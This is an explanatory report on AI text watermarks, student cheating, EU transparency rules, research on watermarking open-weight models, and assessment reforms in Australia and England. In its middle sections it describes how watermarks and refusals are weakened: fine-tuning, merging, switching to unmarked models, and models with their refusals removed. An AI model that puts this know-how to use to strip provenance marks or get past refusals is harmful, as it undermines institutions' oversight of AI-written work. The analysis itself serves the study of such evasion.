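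The main requirement for running a model at home is memory. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model, on a laptop. Its parameters take up 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes at four bits, plus some working memory. A well-equipped laptop can hold that, but one with eight gigabytes can't. An eight-billion-parameter model would need only about four gigabytes at four bits, though it would probably write a worse essay. The largest open-weight models are too big for any ordinary laptop.

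A student can avoid the hardware problem by using a website. Puccetti's list of popular chat services includes DeepSeek and Mistral, whose developers also release model weights. These sites are as easy to use as ChatGPT. However, the company that runs the site controls how each word is drawn, so it can add a watermark, and in the EU it must. In the EU, then, the hardest students to cover with a watermark are those who run a model themselves.

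The student in Ohio can get an unmarked essay more easily from ChatGPT, which doesn't watermark text there by default. As long as that remains true, open-weight models are a secondary problem for American schools.

### How many students would switch?

Willison wrote about someone who is "determined to cheat", but the conclusion that watermarks are ineffective covers everybody who cheats. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how many cheaters are that determined.

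Unlike a chatbot that refuses, one that adds an invisible watermark still gives students a good essay. They will switch to another model only if they know about the watermark, believe the school can check for it, know of a model without one and think switching is worth the effort.

There is little direct evidence of how many students would switch. OpenAI's 2023 survey covered ChatGPT users in general, not students who cheat. Puccetti notes that ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot even though its competitors' models follow instructions similarly well. Habit and convenience evidently keep many people using it. Until recently, though, ChatGPT users had no watermark to avoid, and students may be more willing to switch once a few classmates have been caught.

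It also matters which students switch. Suppose that 100 students hand in 300-word essays from watermarked chatbots, and that the school can check for all the marks. A third of the students paste the text unchanged and the rest replace a quarter of the words. This roughly matches HEPI's finding that about twice as many students edit generated text as paste it in directly. With OpenAI's detection rates of 92% for unedited text and 17% after heavy editing, the results would be:

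| Students who switch to an unmarked model | Essays flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| 30, in equal proportion from both groups | 29 |
| 30, all of whom would have edited the text | 37 |
| All 67 who would have edited the text | 30 |

The students most likely to seek out an unmarked model are probably those who would otherwise have edited the output of a marked one. The detector already misses most of these students, so their switching would barely change how many are caught. Even if all of them switched, the detector would still catch most of those who paste text in without editing it.

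The argument is therefore sound for determined students but overstated for the rest. Some students are certainly careless, as McCrain's Batman test showed.

The table also applies only if the school can run every company's detector, and hardly any school can. At present, this lack of access probably limits watermarks more than open-weight models do.

### Do unfiltered models matter for coursework?

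Unfiltered models, which have had their refusals removed, are useful to people whose requests other models decline. Students rarely need one to write an essay, because mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT already do coursework on request.

This would change if the large providers began to refuse coursework reliably. Every refused student would then have to switch models or give up, so the substitution argument is stronger against refusals than against watermarks. Even then, many students wouldn't need an altered model, because an ordinary open-weight model whose developer never trained it to decline essays would do as well.

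During the gaokao, the Chinese companies limited switching between chatbots by restricting theirs at the same time. The EU's rules on marking AI output have a similar effect for watermarks, but they don't require anyone to make a chatbot refuse to write an essay.

### The legal position of open-weight providers

The EU's AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not from the transparency duties in Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish between a complete AI system, such as a chatbot, and a component, such as the model inside it. The provider of an open-source system that generates text must mark the text. A developer that releases only the model has no such duty, although the Commission encourages such developers to build in a mark where proportionate and feasible.

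| Activity | Is there a duty to mark the text under Article 50(2)? |
|---|---|
| Offering a chatbot in the EU that runs on an open-weight model | Yes |
| Building an essay-writing app on downloaded weights and offering it in the EU | Yes, for the company that offers the app |
| Publishing the weights alone | No, only encouragement |
| Using an AI system to write one's own homework | No |

The last row is one of the Commission's own examples of purely personal use. Other rules, including the university's, still apply to the student.

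The same company can appear in two rows. If DeepSeek offers its chatbot in the EU, it has to mark the chatbot's text, but it can publish the weights of the same model without a mark. A download that combined the weights with a ready-made chat program might count as a system, in which case the duty to mark text would apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

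The rules also cover providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. But the Commission says incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the rules if it doesn't offer its system in the EU. A student in Amsterdam who finds a way to use an American essay site that doesn't serve Europe may therefore receive text that the site has lawfully left unmarked.

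The voluntary Code of Practice doesn't close the gap for bare models. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the Code's first draft suggested developers of open-weight models encode a mark in the weights during training, which would help companies that build products on those models to comply. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that model developers may also sign the Code. But the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, states that the Code imposes no obligations beyond the Act. An unmarked model can therefore remain on a download site whatever the Code recommends.

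Where the duty does apply, a company's rivals have to mark their text too, which weakens Willison's point that watermarking puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic began marking Claude's output as the rules took effect (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). OpenAI followed to comply with the same rules (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*). The timing suggests that the common rule led both companies to act.

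### Teaching a model to watermark its own text

Users who run an open model themselves control how it picks each word, so they can remove the usual watermark. A developer could instead change the model's weights so that ordinary software produces marked text. Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested a way of doing this called watermark distillation. They trained a copy of Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, to imitate the original with a watermark switched on.

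In one version, the training adjusts the copy's probabilities to reduce

Σ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i)),

averaged over many positions in the training texts. Here q(i) is the probability that the watermarked original gives to token i, and p(i) is the copy's probability for the same token. The sum is zero when the two models agree completely. In the other version, the watermarked original writes 640,000 passages and the copy learns from those.

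How well this worked depended on the watermark. The first version of the training worked very well when only the preceding token determined the green list. The chance of unmarked text matching the watermark as strongly as a typical 200-token passage from the trained model was about seven in a billion. When the two preceding tokens determined the list, that chance was 10%, so the match was useless as evidence. For Aaronson's rule with four preceding tokens, it was 40%, close to the 50% expected with no watermark.

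A likely reason is how much the copy has to learn. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 possible green lists if one preceding token determines the list, and about a billion if two do. Training for five times as long, on more text, reduced the 10% to 1.2%, so the subtler pattern can be learned but takes more training. A single green list that never changes is the easiest pattern to learn, but it is also easier for an outsider to work out, because the model favours the same words everywhere.

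Gu and colleagues also found that the learned watermark disappeared when they trained the copy further on ordinary web text. They left this problem to later work.

### A watermark with a proof

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues watermarked a model without further training. They added a small random number, called a bias, to the score of each token in the vocabulary and stored these biases permanently in the model's last layer. The list of biases is the secret key. To check a text, the detector adds up the biases of all the distinct tokens in it. The total should be near zero for ordinary writing and clearly positive for the model's.

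The standard deviation of the random numbers, ε, sets the strength of the mark. With ε at 0.5, a typical change multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 1.6. Christ and colleagues tested two small, old models on stories, essays and code of about 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or above, the detector caught at least 80% of the smaller model's answers.

They also proved that the mark is hard to remove without ruining the model. The proof assumes that the attacker has the marked model but doesn't know the original biases, and that the attacker's guesses about them are spread evenly around the marked biases. Without knowing which way to move the biases, the attacker has to change them far more than the developer did. For a vocabulary of n tokens, adding the mark takes a change of about ε√n, while removing it takes at least about εn/√(log n). In one test, adding random changes twice as large as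 the mark's reduced the quality score to zero, but the detector still caught at least half of the answers.

The guarantee is weaker for short essays. With ε at 0.3, the mathematical limit on missed texts only becomes meaningful above about 125 different tokens, and most answers in the experiment had fewer than 100. Gloaguen and colleagues point out a more practical weakness, which is that popular open-weight models have no biases in their last layer, so the developer has to add a component to hold them, and a user can switch that component off.

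### What happens when people modify the model

People often alter open-weight models before sharing them, by compressing them to save memory, averaging the parameters of two models to combine their strengths (merging), or training them further on a subject (fine-tuning). Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether watermarks in Llama 2 7B survived these changes. The table gives detection rates for 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 5%. GaussMark, a third method, adds random noise to the model's existing weights.

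| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Christ and colleagues' biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to four bits | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Short fine-tuning on maths | 75% | 67% | 69% |
| Short fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text for five times as long | 22% | 23% | 29% |

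Each figure comes from only 100 passages, but the pattern is clear. Quantization does almost no damage to the watermark, so a student who runs the official version of a watermarked model on a laptop would still produce watermarked text. Fine-tuning the whole model on web text destroys most of the watermark.

Few students would fine-tune a model to hand in an essay, but only one person has to do it and share the result. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. Most people who modify a model have no interest in its watermark and may weaken it by accident. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals could also weaken the watermark, which is one way unfiltered models might matter for coursework after all.

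Training for longer on watermarked text helped, but not enough. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, on about nine billion tokens instead of 40 million. After the longer fine-tuning on web text, detection at a 1% false positive rate was 57% or 63%, depending on whether the model had learned the watermark from the start or afterwards. With the shorter training, it was 47%.

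### Attempts to make the mark last

Scharff and colleagues designed their training method to protect the mark against merging. At each training step, they temporarily mix the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions and adjust the marked model so that the mixture still produces watermarked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection after a merge by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The method didn't stop fine-tuning from weakening the mark. When they fine-tuned marked models on maths or German, detection in that subject fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. Outside the subject, it fell to between 28% and 40%.

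*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports better results with a different design. Only the model's last layer is altered, which converts the internal representation of the text so far into scores for the next token. The altered layer uses that representation to select from a fixed set of green lists, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Rewording should therefore damage this watermark less than one that depends on the exact preceding tokens.

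The detector caught at least 99% of unedited passages at a 1% false positive rate. After another language model paraphrased the text, it still caught 91% of passages from Llama 2 7B and 79% from Mistral 7B. Bakshi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who discards the altered layer and trains a new one. After 800 million tokens of training, the model still wrote far worse than the marked version.

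They then fine-tuned the marked Llama model to follow instructions, as developers commonly do to turn a basic model into a chatbot. The detector still caught every passage that continued a news article, but only about 70% of answers to instructions. The lower figure is more relevant to schools, because an essay question is an instruction. It is still far better than the result for the distilled green list, where detection of such answers fell to 9%.

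OpenStamp would also be difficult for a school to use. Its detector measures how much more probable a text is under the marked model than under the original. Human writing has no fixed average on this measure, so the false positive rate has to be measured on sample texts, as it is for an AI-text classifier. Only the developer has the original weights needed for the comparison, so a school would need access to a detector from every developer whose models its students use.

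The developer also has to keep those original weights secret. Anyone who had them could run the unmarked model instead, so Bakshi and colleagues say the method doesn't work for models whose original weights are already public. Even if every developer marked its next open-weight model, students could keep using the unmarked ones they can download today, many of which are good enough for coursework.

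## What do schools rely on instead, and what role is left for watermarks and refusals?

Several education authorities now want more of the grade to come from supervised work, regardless of whether AI companies watermark text or refuse coursework requests. If laptops aren't allowed in the supervised room, students can't use open-weight models on them.

### New South Wales limits take-home tasks

Half of a student's result in the Higher School Certificate (HSC), the qualification at the end of Year 12 in New South Wales, Australia, comes from tasks that schools set themselves. In August 2026 the state's education minister, Prue Car, asked for a complete moratorium on unsupervised take-home tasks, according to Information Age's *NSW restricts take-home assessments over AI fears* (2026). On 1 September the government announced a compromise that lets schools set one take-home task per course,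 worth at most 15% of the school-based mark, or 7.5% of the total.

NESA, the state's standards authority, added the limit to its rules on 16 September. Its *Formal assessment programs and tasks* defines an in-school task as one that students complete in a classroom, in an exam setting or under teacher-approved monitoring. Every other task counts as take-home. The definition allows approved monitoring for students enrolled in distance education, so supervision matters more than location. Schools still decide how many in-school tasks to set and can choose from exams, oral tasks and process diaries, according to EducationHQ's *Nation-leading AI rule change for students a step in the right direction* (2026).

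The cap limits how much a student can gain by cheating. If a chatbot raises a take-home mark by 20 percentage points, the overall result rises by at most 1.5 points, before any later adjustment of school marks. At a school where take-home tasks had made up 60% of the school-based mark, the same help would have added six points.

But 14 HSC courses with major projects or practical exams are exempt, including History Extension, Visual Arts and English Extension 2. A long project done partly at home gives a student many chances to use a chatbot, so the rule doesn't cover some of the most exposed work. Information Age reports that NESA's board will consider further advice on individual subjects for 2028 and beyond. The limit applies to students who started Year 12 in October 2026, and to Year 11 from the start of 2027, so nobody has yet completed a course under it.

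### Australia's advice to universities

Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has avoided setting a single rule for universities. It commissioned *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025) to set out the options, and describes the advice as non-prescriptive. Lodge and colleagues consider it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. A university therefore has to allow AI within set limits, design a task in which using it makes no difference to what the student demonstrates, or supervise the student directly.

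They also warn that allowing any AI use in a task usually means allowing it for the whole task. The simulated classroom in the section on detector results supports this, because its detector missed most of the essays that went only slightly beyond the permitted grammar correction.

Lodge and colleagues describe three ways to organise "secure" tasks, meaning tasks that give good evidence of what students can do without unauthorised help.

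| Approach | Where the secure tasks go | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole degree | At several important points in the degree | Fewer secure tasks overall | Teaching teams must coordinate, and few flexible degrees have tried it |
| Every unit | At least one in each unit | Quick to introduce, and lecturers keep control | Staff have to keep dozens of separate tasks secure |
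| Combination | Across groups of units, such as a major, with some in single units | The university can introduce it in stages | Students face different arrangements, and some outcomes may go unchecked |

At a university with 5,000 students who each take eight units a year, securing every unit would mean at least 40,000 individual assessments a year. Testing each student six times over a three-year degree would mean about 10,000 a year. Lodge and colleagues regard this whole-degree approach as the most comprehensive, but say it suits professional degrees better than ones in which students choose most of their units.

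In the unit-based approach, students must complete the secure task satisfactorily to pass the unit. Without that condition, a supervised exam may not stop students from passing with a chatbot's work. A student who gets 90% on a chatbot's essay worth 60% of the unit and 10% on an exam worth the other 40% would finish with 58%, a pass at many universities.

The University of New England in New South Wales openly separates "assurance tasks" from "learning tasks", such as essays and quizzes that prepare students for the assurance tasks. Students may use AI in assurance tasks only with explicit permission, but may always use it in learning tasks. The university therefore has no reason to check learning tasks for watermarks.

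### What England's regulators recommend

The Office for Students has told universities that secure approaches, designed to stop students from using AI, "will often be the most effective". It adds that assessments which make responsible use of AI will often be positive, as long as they still measure what students know. The Guardian summarised this as advice to "return to traditional exams and in-person presentations". Rust (2026) quotes that summary in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* and replies that protecting the integrity of assessment does not mean scrapping coursework. The regulator's wording supports this view, since "often" allows for other methods.

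Others object to the exams themselves. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) considers "analogue" exams a poor test of students' skills. This is a good argument where graduates will use AI for the same task at work, but it is less convincing where a course has to certify what students can do without AI.

Universities have reason to follow the advice, because the regulator can sanction institutions that fail its requirements, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). Universities and students told the researchers they wanted to know how those requirements apply to AI. In response, the regulator published a guide to effective practice, described in the Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026). Policy Exchange argues that unsupervised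 online exams already break the requirements, according to MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026).

Ofqual said in July that plans for written coursework in school qualifications would face "far more scrutiny" as England reforms its exams, according to *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026). Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (Ofqual, 2026) followed on 18 November and also covers the misuse of wearable technology. Supervised exams need protection too if candidates can bring in connected devices that look like ordinary watches or glasses.

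### What each substitute can verify

No substitute verifies everything a take-home essay was supposed to show.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing | The student can do the work alone in the time allowed | Research, revision and longer arguments |
| Oral examination | The student understands the work and can defend it | Who wrote the text |
| Linked tasks | New work follows from the student's earlier work | AI use in the new work, or in both |
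| Record of drafting | The text developed over time | Whether the student composed the words or copied them |

**Supervised writing** is the easiest to scale, since a few invigilators can watch a large hall, but it is hardest on students who live far from campus. They could be proctored remotely, but that doesn't detect a chatbot on a phone and may not stop an agent built into the browser. Lodge and colleagues want universities to scrutinise any assessment that students complete digitally, and to consider whether they can still show that students in a fully online degree have learned.

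They also fear that universities will turn to timed exams out of familiarity and make existing inequities worse. A student with chronic pain might write an excellent essay over two weeks but a poor one in two hours. In New South Wales, NESA requires schools to make reasonable adjustments for students with disabilities without restricting the marks they can get. NESA announced on 13 October that students with permanent needs can now apply from Year 10 for special arrangements in their HSC exams. Extra time or a separate room helps many students but requires more staff and rooms.

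Take-home exams had educational benefits that a school may lose by dropping them. VU Amsterdam's guidance for lecturers cites a 2011 study by Rich in which students preparing for a take-home exam reviewed their textbook and notes more often than those preparing for an in-class exam, and were more likely to summarise the material in their own words. The study predates chatbots, and a student who expects a chatbot to write the answers has much less reason to prepare this way.

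**Oral examinations** take a lot of staff time in large classes. Examining 300 students for 15 minutes each takes one examiner 75 hours, and using two examiners doubles the staff time. Examining a random fifth of the class would take one examiner 15 hours. Online students can take part by video call, but Lodge and colleagues name deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice, as a risk for digital assessment. A student could also read a chatbot's answers from a second screen. Students who are deaf, have a stammer or become very anxious may need written questions or more time.

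A student may also fully understand an essay they didn't write. A history examiner might accept that, but a teacher of academic writing could not.

**Linked tasks** need few extra resources. The London School of Economics guidance *Take-home assessment* suggests connecting a take-home task to an assessment the student has already completed, to help prove authorship. For example, students could write an argument by hand in class in week four, then submit an essay that develops it in week eight. This works for large classes, and for online students if the university can supervise the first task. But a student can give the first piece to a chatbot and ask it to continue in the same style, so the link makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out.

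**Records of drafting** can also be faked. A chatbot can write a process diary as easily as the essay, much like Lancaster's reflection on an invented work placement. A document's version history is harder to invent, but a student can type out a chatbot's essay slowly over several evenings. Honest students who dictate their work could also look suspicious, since whole paragraphs may appear in the history at once. Records are perhaps more useful for clearing students, as an earlier draft helped clear the Dutch student in Groningen.

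### Does the risk of detection change what students do?

Authorities also rely on students being afraid to cheat. In November, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, warned that students who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A-level, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026). If losing a qualification is 50 times as bad as a better coursework mark is good, then by the formula in the first section, cheating is not worthwhile if it raises a student's expected chance of punishment by more than two percentage points.

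But no penalty deters students who think that honest work is just as likely to get them punished. HEPI's *Ethical AI in higher education* describes research that found a "low-trust culture" in which vague rules lead students to hide even legitimate AI use. This suggests that some students are close to thinking this way. Clearer rules could therefore strengthen deterrence even if detection doesn't improve.

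Guilt can also hold students back. One student in the same research said "I would feel so guilty" about using AI, and the researchers traced the guilt partly to discomfort about presenting the work as their own. In Schools Week's *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), Bauckham also appeals to students' interest in learning, warning that they risk exchanging a short-term grade for a longer-term gap. These motives may matter a good deal, but one student's remark can't show how common they are, and detection doesn't strengthen them.

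Random oral examinations can create a risk that students find hard to avoid. Suppose a university examines one student in five, and 80% of those who handed in a chatbot's essay can't explain it. Cheating then carries a 16% chance of punishment. If 5% of honest students also fail to explain their work and are punished the same way, their risk is 1%. Cheating therefore raises the risk by 15 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about seven times the gain to deter a student who knows these odds.

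A watermark can be much more likely than selective oral examinations to catch a student who pastes in unedited text. But a student can bring that risk close to zero by using a chatbot whose watermark the school can't check, which wouldn't change their chance of being called to an oral examination.

The main survey figures predate the marking rules that took effect in August, so they can't show whether students have changed their behaviour since. HEPI conducted its newest survey in December 2025. *Does 'AI‑watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?* (Bassett, 2026) cites a Turnitin report, published in July 2026, that found some form of AI in more than 53% of Australian university submissions. Either could serve as a baseline.

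A later fall in the number of watermarked essays would be hard to interpret, because students may have stopped using chatbots, switched to ones without watermarks or edited more heavily. A university with access to a detector could run a better test by announcing watermark checks in only some classes, chosen at random, and then giving every class the same supervised follow-up task. If the announcement led students to do more of the work themselves, those classes should do better on the task than the others.

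### The case for watermarks

Shreeharsh Kelkar of the University of California, Berkeley, argues in the Chronicle of Higher Education that watermarking offers a solution to cheating with language models, according to Academica's summary, *How watermarking offers a solution to AI-based cheating*. He discusses watermarks that AI companies add to their models' output. He also discusses in-context watermarks, where a course platform would alter the assignment so that a model's answer carries a pattern. He acknowledges obstacles and calls on everyone involved to work together to find a reliable method.

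Cooperation between course platforms and AI companies could remove some of the obstacles described earlier. A platform could apply for access to the companies' detectors on behalf of thousands of schools. It could also digitally sign its hidden instructions so that models could tell them from an attacker's. But the companies would have to agree to this, and a signature wouldn't help if a student retyped the question or used a downloaded model that doesn't check for one.

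Ofgang (2026), in *4 Steps To Prevent AI Writing Schools and Universities Should Take*, also puts watermarks first. Ofgang, a writing professor, complains that education has treated AI writing as an "unconquerable evil" when more commitment could fix it. He cites a study by Virginia Tech researchers in which all but six of 77 students used AI to help them write, and nearly half had it write entire essays. The sample is small, but watermarks are most likely to catch students who ask for a complete essay and don't rewrite it.

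### The case for changing assessment regardless

Mark Bassett, who directs academic quality, standards and integrity at Charles Sturt University in Australia, thinks it would be "unwise" to rely on watermarks or detectors. Students can evade watermarks with other AI tools, a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and a detector for Claude can't recognise an essay from DeepSeek. Bassett wrote this in August, before OpenAI released its text watermark and Anthropic released a detector, but none of his objections depended on their absence.

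Bassett wants teachers to look for evidence of learning instead, through assessments that build on each other and at least some secure tasks. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025), by a co-author of the TEQSA advice, likewise favours redesigning assessments over an "arms race of detection". But Bassett also says that returning to in-person assessment isn't workable for fully online students and doesn't prepare anyone to use AI. His preferred secure tasks include oral presentations, which online students could give by video, though with the risks already mentioned.

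Kelkar and Bassett disagree mainly about how much reliability a school needs. A university that wants to certify every graduate's ability can't accept a method that students can avoid by switching chatbots, so Bassett is right about grades that matter. A teacher who wants fewer pasted essays in a weekly assignment can accept many misses, so Kelkar's proposal could be useful there. But a detector could also create the "false sense of security" that Bassett warns of. A university that keeps an unsupervised final exam because it has a watermark detector may be worse off than one that has no detector and moves the exam into a supervised hall.

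### What is left for watermarks and refusals

Watermarks are most relevant to unsupervised work that counts towards a grade and where AI is banned or limited. Reforms are shrinking this category. Such work can now make up no more than 7.5% of the result in most HSC courses, and at UNE this category doesn't include learning tasks.

The best remaining use for watermarks in schools is probably in the exempt HSC courses, at least where the project is a long piece of writing rather than a painting or a dance. Longer texts keep more of the watermark after editing, and a teacher who has supervised a project for months has drafts and conversations to compare with a detector's result. Online degrees are another candidate because their universities have the fewest alternatives, but their unsupervised students can also most easily choose a model that doesn't watermark its output.

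Refusals and tutoring modes are more useful for practice work than for graded work. The Office for Students warns that students who let AI replace reading or problem-solving can miss the "productive struggle" they need in order to learn. If the grade depends on a later supervised task, a student gains little by having a chatbot do the practice and has a reason to choose a tool that gives hints. The Turkish maths experiment supports this use, since the guardrailed tutor largely avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did to later exam results.
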